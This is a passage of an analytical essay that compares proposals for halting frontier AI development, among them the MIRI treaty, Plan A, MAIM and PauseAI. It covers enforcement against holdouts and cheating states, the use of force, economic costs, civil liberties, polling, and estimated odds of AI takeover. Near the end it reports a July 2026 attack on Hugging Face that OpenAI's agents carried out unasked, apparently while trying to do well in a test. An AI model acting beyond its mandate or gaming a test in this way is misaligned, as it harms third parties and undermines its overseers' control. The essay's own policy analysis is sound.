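3. The attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and other members promise not to retaliate.
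4. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a member that used force improperly.

Any member can act alone, without prior approval. It needs only "credible" evidence, which the definitions make easy to find. Unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a country has only used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a chatbot in its own language. The response must be proportionate, which ought to protect such a country, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

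MIRI's earlier treaty has almost the same wording on force. The main difference is who reviews the use of force. Under the earlier text, a majority of the fifteen-member council could condemn an American strike and would report to a conference of all the parties. Under the later agreement, the US and China could each veto a finding against themselves. The later text also lets the council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member can build the capacity to race after leaving. Its articles on purpose and force mostly drop "shall", the word treaty lawyers normally use for a binding duty.

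Taiwan shows why the reviewer matters. China could accuse a Taiwanese chipmaker of diverting chips and seize the company's inventory as a protective action. If Chinese forces then stayed, they would be breaking the agreement, but China could veto any finding that they were.

International law gives Article XII only weak support. Its claimed legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far that right covers an attack that hasn't happened yet, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty also can't bind a state that never joined it, so the target and its allies would have made no promise not to retaliate. The Security Council could authorise force, but any permanent member could veto it.

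MIRI's summary presents the article as a way to avoid war, because it gives frightened governments milder steps to try first. This is a fair point, since states have attacked one another's weapons programmes when no such rules existed, and a written list of those steps might make them slower to attack.

### A smaller state that hosts development

Plan A offers other countries incentives to join. In Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, they follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the resulting wealth. They would have some say but no real vote. He calls including them "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

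That seems right for most countries, as long as the US and China control who can buy chips. It is less convincing for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. Alexander assumes places like these are client states "kept on very short leashes". But the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 only after months of American pressure, and they would give up much more under Plan A.

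Friedman thinks the scenario ignores how hard such countries would bargain. He expects them to want exemptions, security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits, and he rejects the claim that getting the whole world to take part would be "surprisingly easy". His main example is the proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival superpower could easily destroy them.

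Kyle Corbitt, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is "a soft target for the US". Mowshowitz thinks they would if they were paid enough. He may be right, but Canada would charge much more to host a target than an ordinary data centre, and would probably want a promise that nobody would attack without warning.

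The MIRI agreement offers a small state less, but its threats are clearer. If an American AI company tried to escape the halt by moving to a country outside the coalition, it could take its researchers. To move its chips, however, it would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval from the technical body, which would normally refuse. The host country could offer land and electricity but would have very few chips to power.

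Other plans have less leverage over a host like this. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty works through safety institutes in member countries, which have no authority over a developer abroad. *A Narrow Path* proposes a tribunal, but a state that has never accepted its jurisdiction could ignore it. The plan's joint laboratory might be more useful, because members could reserve its results for countries that sign. ControlAI also expects countries that have passed the laws it proposes to press others to follow.

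### A major power that never joins

Neither the MIRI agreement nor Plan A can begin without both the US and China. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow once it understands the danger, partly because of US and Chinese influence. They offer no way to proceed if either country refuses, except for their early stages of confidence-building.

Plan A expects China to agree because it is behind. A co-author, replying to a critic in an AI Futures Project discussion, conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. If China did catch up, the US would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally gains more from one. That only partly helps, because both countries have to agree at the same time, so whichever is ahead has to fear the technology itself as well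 as losing.

If China refused a deal, an American president could turn to Plan B and sabotage Chinese projects to gain time. For example, if China were six months behind and sabotage delayed it by another three, the US would have nine months to spend on safety instead of six, provided that its own companies stopped racing one another. A law would have to force them to stop, so Plan B needs much the same domestic regulation as a deal.

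China could also retaliate, and the US has far more data centres to lose. American sabotage might delay China by three months but provoke attacks that delay the US for longer. Plan B therefore works best if the US can keep its role in the sabotage secret, which gets harder with every operation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of mutual sabotage could keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

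*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation. A state would first spy on its rival's projects, then covertly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that states could already do much of this, so deterrence doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, founded the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm, CAIS AF, built its advice on the US government's AI Action Plan around the strategy's three parts: nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

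MAIM's great advantage is that nobody has to sign anything. Critics, including analysts at RAND, dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. The main objections are:

- **The line is unclear.** Radar can detect a missile launch, but a bid for dominance may look like an ordinary commercial training run until it is nearly finished.
- **Sabotage may only cause delay.** The target can restore a model from a backup, repair its data centre and try again, so the saboteur has to keep attacking.
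- **The attacker has to go first.** A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a strike, whereas MAIM requires a government to start a conflict because of what might happen later.
- **Targets can become harder to hit.** A state that expects sabotage will bury its data centres, spread them out or disconnect them from outside networks.

Friedman makes a related argument against Plan A's mutual threat to data centres. He calls data centres "valuable economic hostages" that, unlike nuclear forces, are not built to survive an attack, and a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. The objection applies more strongly to MAIM, because under Plan A each side's inspectors could at least check whether an alarm was real.

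The most serious of these problems seems to be that MAIM doesn't clearly define what would trigger an attack, and an agreement could largely solve this. The MIRI text permits the same kinds of attack as MAIM, but it ties them to a published training limit and gives a suspected state time to explain itself. MAIM may accurately describe what the great powers will do if they never reach an agreement, but as a plan it leaves each of them to guess when the others will strike.

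### A member that cheats or withdraws

If a member cheats, MIRI's council can call for sanctions or the surrender of chips, and it can recommend that others use force against that member. Any member can also act alone, so the American and Chinese vetoes would not fully protect those two countries. If the US found a secret Chinese project and China blocked a verdict, the US could still claim the right to sabotage the project.

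According to Plan A, a covert project would not be worth the trouble. Its chance of victory in the plan's scenario is below 10%, according to a passage a reader quotes in an AI Futures Project discussion. The reader objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if its project failed. But the reader leaves out what would happen if China were caught. The race would restart with China behind, and its newest data centres would be the first targets. A government that thought it was very unlikely to be caught might well agree with the reader, though.

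A member may also leave openly under Article XV of the MIRI agreement, which allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. During that year, the departing state must either send its larger chip clusters and chipmaking machines to a council-approved place abroad or "render them permanently inoperable". It can still become the target of protective actions after it leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for making a state disarm before it leaves.

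A state that leaves to build AI has no reason to obey this rule. If China gave notice and sent the inspectors home the same day, it could train a model on Grok 4's scale in about a week with two million H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed. The articles on the council and on withdrawal also don't suspend a council member that has given notice, so the US or China could veto every proposal about where its own chips should go.

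The drafters mention three stronger safeguards in their commentary but leave them out of the text:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters.
- New chips could need regular approval from several parties to go on working.
- Members could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it.

Chips that need regular approval look like the best of these options, because the other parties could stop renewing approval instead of attacking anyone. A government might threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, so approvals should probably last months rather than days. Existing chips would still need some other safeguard.

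### A company or private group

A private group in a member state is the easiest case, because the government can use its police. Scher and colleagues want undercover officers to pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and investigators to watch smugglers and repair shops. They also want governments to buy chips, including broken ones that could be repaired, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites. Paying owners would probably uncover more small clusters than raids would, and it would cost little compared with the rest of the plan.

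Article XII covers any "State or other actor", so if a group worked in a country whose government couldn't or wouldn't stop it, another member could attack the group's data centre directly. The agreement gives the host country no right to be consulted first, even if it is innocent.

Plan A would refuse chips to unlicensed buyers but give companies a legal way to compete. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach comparable levels of capability. A company that can expect this has less reason to break the rules than one that must stop work altogether. PauseAI relies on training approval and developer liability, but these measures won't deter a group that expects to win outright.

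| Case | PauseAI | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power never joins | No provision | Cannot start without the US and China; others face denial, sanctions and possibly force | If China refuses, the US must choose another plan, such as Plan B |
| Smaller state hosts development | No provision | No AI chips, then sanctions and possibly force | Data centres, AI access and a share of gains if it joins; no licensed chips if it doesn't |
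| Member cheats | No provision | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| Member withdraws | No provision | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| Company or private group | Refusal of approval; liability for crimes | National police, buy-backs, and force where no government acts | No licence to buy chips |

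### What happened under the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in more than 50 years is a good record for nuclear weapons. MIRI's drafters think one failure with superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they want a much stricter regime than the treaty they are using as a model.

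The states that stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced penalties they could bear. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such sales. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the US imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, although it still hadn't joined the treaty. Israel has never faced comparable sanctions. A large country can apparently stay outside a treaty until its allies and trading partners are no longer willing to enforce the rules against it.

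South Africa is a more encouraging case. It secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991, as its government prepared to end apartheid and the country's isolation. By then it had less reason to want the bombs, which may have mattered more than any pressure to give them up.

North Korea exposed the weakness of the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and announced in January 2003 that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions didn't stop the programme. The longer notice period in MIRI's plan would help only if the other members used it to remove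 the departing state's chips.

An AI agreement should be able to deny chips to a holdout much more effectively than the nuclear treaty denied plutonium to North Korea, at least until training needs far fewer chips. North Korea, though poor and isolated, made plutonium with technology from the 1940s and 1950s. It could not make advanced AI chips without machines that only a few companies in the world can build. Chips also wear out, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

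### Force against a nuclear-armed holdout

The precedents MIRI cites for using force all involve countries without nuclear weapons. The US bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The US and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. No country has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme but decided against it.

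Limited attacks on nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war, however. In 2025 India bombed Pakistani air bases and Ukraine destroyed Russian strategic bombers on the ground, and neither attack led to one. A strike on one data centre is therefore imaginable. But those attackers were already in open conflict with their targets, and if the holdout kept rebuilding, the risk of nuclear war would grow with each strike.

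Advocates of an agreement reply that a nuclear-armed state has as much to fear from superintelligence as anyone else. In its summary, MIRI writes that "it is in no one's interest to build superhuman machines which subsequently go rogue." Kokotajlo makes a similar case for China's cooperation. This is a good reason to expect few holdouts, but it does little to make the threat of force credible. A government that shares the fear will probably join, or at least refrain from building superintelligence. The coalition would need to threaten only a government that doesn't share it, and that government would see an attack as an attempt to keep it weak.

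The threat also has to make sense for the attacker. Let *p* be the probability that the project ends in catastrophe if everyone leaves it alone, *s* the share of that risk an attack would remove, and *q* the probability that the attack starts a nuclear war. If *A* and *W* are the harms from the AI catastrophe and the war, attacking is the lesser evil when

*p* × *s* × *A* > *q* × *W*.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe and a nuclear war would be equally bad, and that attacking an AI project would halve the chance that it causes a catastrophe. A leader who puts that chance at 10% without an attack should then attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5%. For a leader who puts it at 1%, the limit is 0.5%. The attacker can accept a higher risk of war if the AI catastrophe would mean extinction and the war would leave survivors. But an attack that only delays the project for a few months barely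 reduces the danger.

The threat is credible only if the attacker's leaders believe that *p* is high and the holdout knows they believe it. Today's leaders mostly don't believe that *p* is high. Cyber sabotage and seizing chips at sea have a much lower *q*, so they would be easier to threaten and carry out.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips outside the agreement

If a medium-sized country without nuclear weapons refused to join and built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips would cost about $4 billion and draw about 140 megawatts. In 2024 xAI said it had built a cluster of this size in 122 days. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, a training run would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 145 days. Construction and training together could take about nine months.

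| Stage | The non-member | Under the MIRI agreement | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Looks for chips | Members refuse sales and intercept smuggled shipments | The US and China refuse a licence but offer to put monitored data centres there |
| Months 1–4 | Builds the data centre | Members impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council | The offer stands, and both governments can add pressure |
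| First day of training | Passes 10²⁴ FLOP | The run counts as an attempt at superintelligence, so members may sabotage or bomb the site | The run is far behind the legal frontier |
| Month 9 | Has a model on Grok 4's scale | Members must stop further runs | The country has a worse model than the one it was offered |

Getting the chips would be the hardest part. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have already taken several times this number into China, but the coalition would track every new chip from the factory. If the country got them anyway, satellites and power records would probably reveal a site this large before it was finished.

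Under the MIRI agreement, members couldn't demand an inspection, because the country never agreed to admit anyone. Sanctions would have about four months to work, whereas those on Iran took years to produce a deal. After that, members could wait for the training run to begin or strike the building while it was still empty, when fewer people would be at risk and there would be no model to copy elsewhere. The article permits action against a state that "imminently intends" to start, so an early strike would be allowed if the evidence of intent was good. The country could reply that it only wanted to run existing models, and without inspectors nobody could prove otherwise. The best response would be to offer it monitored chips for that purpose and treat a refusal as a warning.

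Waiting a little would also be less dangerous than the rules suggest. Models on Grok 4's scale are already in use, so the first run would be a breach but not an emergency. The danger would come from later runs and better methods, so the coalition would have time to try sabotage before considering bombing.

The holdout would be an even less urgent problem under Plan A at first, because the plan's legal research projects would have about a thousand times as many chips. By Gan's square-root rule, the holdout would progress about 32 times more slowly, though it could copy published methods. Joining would also give it better models than it could train by itself. The holdout would become a more serious problem once the legal frontier paused in the mid-2030s. By then the US and China would both want the cluster shut down, and neither would have to fear that the other would defend it.

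If the same country had nuclear weapons, the coalition would probably not bomb it at any stage. The coalition could still refuse to sell it chips, intercept shipments, sabotage the data centre's software or power supply, and keep offering better models in return for inspections. All of these work best before the cluster is running, so the controls on chip sales would matter far more than Article XII.

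## What the plans cost and whether they could be adopted

A halt or slowdown would have large downsides even if every state joined and complied. Scher and colleagues admit that MIRI's agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that industry and financial markets would lose money. Secrets might leak through inspections, and governments might abuse their new powers, though the drafters think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. Critics mostly name the same downsides, but they think these are larger or that accepting them would achieve nothing.

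### What the economy would lose

The economic cost of a halt depends on what AI would otherwise have done. RAND simulated two economies from 2025 to 2045, one using autonomous AI agents and one limiting AI to tools. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster each year on average. A steady gap of that size would make it about twice as large as the other by 2045, but RAND reports nearly four times, perhaps because a few simulations with very fast growth raise the average. RAND assumes that alignment has been solved, so its estimate leaves out the danger that a halt is meant to prevent.

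Most economists expect AI to add much less. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists. They predicted that if AI advanced extremely quickly by 2030, the US economy would be growing by 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

On those figures, a halt would be affordable. If it held annual growth at 2.4% instead of 3.5% for ten years, the economy would end the decade about 10% smaller than it otherwise would have been, and the total loss would be a little over half a year's output. The loss may be smaller than that, because companies would still be finding uses for existing models. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that AI frozen at today's level would still, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did.

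The hardwired pause proposal similarly argues that governments could stop frontier training without "tanking" the US economy, because chip factories would make inference-only chips and data centres would stay open. This is convincing about production but less so about financial markets. Investors have paid for shares in AI companies partly because they expect better models, so they could lose a lot of money on the day the pause was announced, even if every data centre stayed busy.

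### Compensation

Governments would owe chip owners the most if they destroyed working chips. The MIRI agreement leaves chips in private hands and lets owners run existing models on them, so owners would lose only the extra income they could have earned from training. Under the hardwired pause, many old chips would be nearly worn out by the time replacements arrived.

Replacing a million H100s would cost $40 billion, at about $40,000 each. Buying out the three million H100-equivalents that Google had in late 2025 would cost about $120 billion at that price. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the investment commitments for projects such as OpenAI's Stargate at $500 billion.

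Waiting would make a buyout more expensive. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The scenario figures in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) imply a price of roughly $6,400 to $10,000 each by then, so buying them all would cost $1.3–2 trillion.

Compensating AI companies for the profits they expected from future models would cost far more. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts often let the government restrict how owners use their property without paying them. Shareholders would therefore probably bear most of the loss, which gives them a strong reason to oppose a halt. Developers of approved models might be partly compensated because nobody could release a better model.

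### Plan A's growth figures

According to Hamamoto, the current version of Plan A forecasts that the American economy will grow by about 50% in 2032. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote that forecasts about 200-fold growth in the world economy during the 2030s, which is an average of 70% a year.

These figures are based on the assumption that AIs and robots can replace people at nearly every job. Their share of all labour, measured by value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to 85% in 2035. A second assumption is that the economy can keep building more of these workers. People take about 20 years to raise and educate, but a factory can make robots that help build the next factory. Many models of economic growth predict explosive growth if machines can do most or all tasks, because each year's output then adds to the next year's workforce.

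The scenario's governments sell permits for compute and robots and pay most of the proceeds to American adults as a citizens' dividend. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, reaches $1 million by 2035 and rises to $10 million by 2040. On Astral Codex Ten in July, Alexander gave figures of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The project has revised the scenario since its release.

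America has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1 million would cost $270 trillion, about nine times the size of today's US economy. If the economy were $36 trillion in 2031, grew by 50% in 2032 and then doubled in each of the next three years, it would reach about $430 trillion in 2035, and the dividend would take more than 60% of that. If growth were only 3.5% a year, even the first payment of $45,000 would take nearly a third of the economy.

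These dollar amounts are adjusted for large changes in prices. In the scenario, automation makes most goods very cheap, while land and other things in fixed supply become more expensive. A million dollars would buy far more manufactured goods than it does now, but it might not be enough to buy a house by the sea.

### Why economists doubt the boom

Published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is about 4% higher by 2040. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change"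 case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

| Forecast or scenario | Economic effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output about 4% higher by 2040 |
| Surveyed economists, if AI advances extremely fast | Growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 |
| Anthropic's extreme case | GDP 32% higher by 2030 |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | Growth of 18% a year |
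| Plan A | Growth of about 50% in 2032, and a world economy 200 times larger after a decade |

Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that production has "weak links", tasks that hold everything else back. A drug company with a brilliant AI chemist still has to wait for clinical trials. Suppose that AI did 85% of the work instantly and for nothing, that people still had to do the other 15%, and that every product needed both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If everybody moved to the remaining tasks, total output could rise at most

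1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 times.

For output to rise 200-fold, people could be essential to no more than 0.5% of the work. Real economies are more flexible than this calculation assumes, because customers can switch to products that need less human work. Even so, Plan A depends heavily on AIs and robots doing almost everything, including jobs where the law or customers now require a person.

Some growth models do support forecasts of a boom. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that explosive growth might occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had thought. Its own model also implied that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI that year, which its researchers found puzzling. That is 50 times the Stargate commitments, so the model may well leave out some important obstacle.

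In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the growth forecast so absurd that he doubts the rest of *AI 2040* too. Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that the economic effects could be much slower without changing the main recommendations. He is right about chip tracking and inspections, which don't depend on fast growth. But slower growth would make Plan A harder to sustain, because the promise of wealth is a large part of what it offers voters and other countries.

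### Civil liberties

In a comment that thezvi reproduces, the technology writer Ramez Naam says Plan A's restrictions violate at least "the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect Americans' free speech and shield them from unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but he thinks their proposals would produce it. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, wants an extremely clear account of the risks and solutions before governments sacrifice property rights or give new institutions great power.

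Mowshowitz answers that free countries already accept serious intrusions, such as tax reporting, the war on drugs and Covid lockdowns, without becoming dictatorships. These examples show that such powers don't always lead to tyranny, but he would like to abolish many of them, so they are a weak argument for adding another. His comparison with a pandemic is more persuasive. If unrestricted AI helped cause one as bad as Covid, governments would probably hurry to impose tighter restrictions than Plan A's.

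The objection that only a world dictatorship could enforce limits on AI is weaker for data centres than for personal computers. Inspecting a few thousand industrial sites is fairly ordinary regulation. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander retells a story he can no longer trace, about a Washington insider infuriated by technologists who raised this objection whenever he proposed rules he thought were obvious. But Alexander also suggests that if small computers could one day train dangerous AI, governments would probably have manufacturers modify phone and laptop chips to prevent it. One reader of the blog, who chooses hardware to avoid such locks, called this the part that really scared them.

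The fear of controls on every laptop is reasonable, because they would affect billions of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Scher and colleagues would exempt home computers. A treaty could make that exemption binding, but the halt might then have to end once home computers were powerful enough to train dangerous models.

Limits on research are harder to defend than limits on chips, because they restrict what people may publish and teach. Plan A avoids most of this problem by making research public, but it requires companies to show that their development is safe. A reader of thezvi objects that this requirement reverses "innocent until proven guilty" and would let opponents of technology block AI forever. But that principle protects people from punishment, and drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The fear that AI would be blocked forever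 is more justified for PauseAI's demand that safety be guaranteed.

Some kinds of pause also give governments more power than other kinds do. In a post that thezvi quotes, Buterin prefers Plan A's mutual threat to data centres over a system in which a few governments could cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. Under Plan A, a government that triggered the destruction of data centres would lose its own computing power too.

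### What polls can show

American polls show broad support for caution. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Given two options, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

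The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves more scrutiny than Gallup's. Both polls predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed opinions.

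Neither result shows that Americans would support a particular treaty. Respondents weren't asked to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, a fall in their pension funds or limits on research. In the same Gallup survey, about four in five also said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both caution and a lead, but MIRI's agreement would give up that lead. A more useful poll would describe an actual deal, its likely drawbacks and the best arguments against it.

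Support can also be broad but weak. Someone who would like AI to slow down may still vote based on taxes or immigration, while an investor or a chipmaker facing large losses will spend heavily to stop the treaty.

### The politics of a deal

Scher and colleagues still concede in the July 2026 version of their agreement that the political will is missing. Semafor's reporter found Plan A "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders put humanity ahead of politics and greed, but thought its promise of prosperity might persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the project's aim was careful analysis, not persuasion.

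Frightened politicians may also want a simpler policy than a slowdown. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post expects the US government to take over the AI companies if it comes to believe in superintelligence. A candidate could explain that policy in one sentence, which would be easier than persuading voters that a deal with China makes sense, because the deal requires them to accept that two unpopular ideas belong together. Nationalisation might make an agreement easier to enforce, but it would put the most capable AI directly under the president's control.

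China may object to the terms. According to Hamamoto, Plan A gives the US 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. One critic on thezvi thinks China might accept equality with the US but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that, if the critic is right, there may be no terms both countries would accept. China might still agree if it expected to fall further behind, since 20% of a much larger total would be more than it has today.

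Opinion can change quickly in an emergency. Dave Kasten, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, compares most reactions to Plan A with predictions made in January 2020 about whether Donald Trump would expand unemployment benefits because of Covid. Few people would have expected him to, but he signed the expansion into law within three months. Covid is an encouraging precedent for emergency spending but a weaker one for a treaty, because governments mostly acted alone and often competed for supplies.

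### The authors' own odds

Plan A puts the chance that it or something similar happens at 5–20%. Hamamoto reports 3–15% from a supplement to the scenario, a lower range perhaps because the supplement defines the plan more narrowly. The table gives the range of five authors' estimates for each plan, along with Lifland's median estimates of what would follow. It separates regulation by the US alone, which the supplement calls Plan C+, from a voluntary slowdown by the leading company.

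| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: Sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: Burn the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: Race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. If his figures are right, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the chance of a takeover by about half a point. That would be worth a lot of effort even if Plan A remained unlikely. However, the estimates come from people who designed Plan A, and its estimated advantage over the other plans depends on judgements that outsiders can't easily test.

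Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, while Lifland's median implies a 28% chance of takeover. They may assume different standards of execution, or Kokotajlo may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. Either risk would be intolerable if the world had a safer alternative.

### If superintelligence is not coming

All these costs are harder to justify for someone who rejects the plans' premise. If AI remains an ordinary technology, a halt would sacrifice growth, restrict research and create powerful inspectorates to prevent something that was never going to happen. Beyond doubting the predicted dates, Timothy B. Lee thinks that even a superintelligence would be much less powerful than these authors believe. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* adds that severe controls can themselves lead to disaster. For instance,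 a mistaken suspicion about a data centre could start a war.

Alexander concedes much of this on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and Plan A hardly matters. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the facts.

Supporters of a halt can reply that they need only a modest probability. Suppose that a ten-year halt costs half a year's output, as in the calculation from the economists' survey, and that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years' output. The halt would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than

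0.5 ÷ 50 = 1 percentage point.

The halt would cost far more if AI would otherwise have caused a boom like the one in Plan A. But AI that could enlarge the economy 200-fold would also be powerful enough to be very dangerous, so a critic can't easily claim both that a halt would prevent the boom and that the AI would be safe. The reply fails against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well below 1%, or who expects the halt itself to cause a war. Another reader of thezvi suggests that a pause might also have smaller benefits, such as time to agree on rules against releasing models that enable mass cyberattacks.

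Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and a plausible chance that an AI would want to do harm. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of a risk of losing control, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to carry it out. It is weaker evidence that an AI would want to do harm, since the agents seem to have been trying to do well in a test.

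The evidence on speed is mixed. Hamamoto reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate, from August 2026, that AI is advancing 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which also fits the idea that AI is speeding up AI research. Naam expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway acceleration. If he is right, progress should level off even as AIs do more of the research, and that would be strong evidence against the plans.

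The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. This undermines the claim that institutions will take decades to adopt AI, but it is weak evidence about whether a superintelligent AI could take over the world.

Economists may also accept that AI will have impressive capabilities but doubt their effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and help run research laboratories. If AI removed the weak links, for instance by running a factory or developing a drug with hardly any human work, that would do more to settle their disagreement with Plan A than passing another benchmark.

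Buterin doesn't know which side is right. He proposes that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a pandemic far worse than Covid. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since companies and governments have already passed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

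A law could make such triggers harder to ignore by giving an agency the power to act as soon as one occurred. But Buterin's examples might come too late if superintelligence follows top-expert AI within two months. A sharp acceleration in AI research would give an earlier warning, though the agency would need reliable access to the companies' internal data to detect it.
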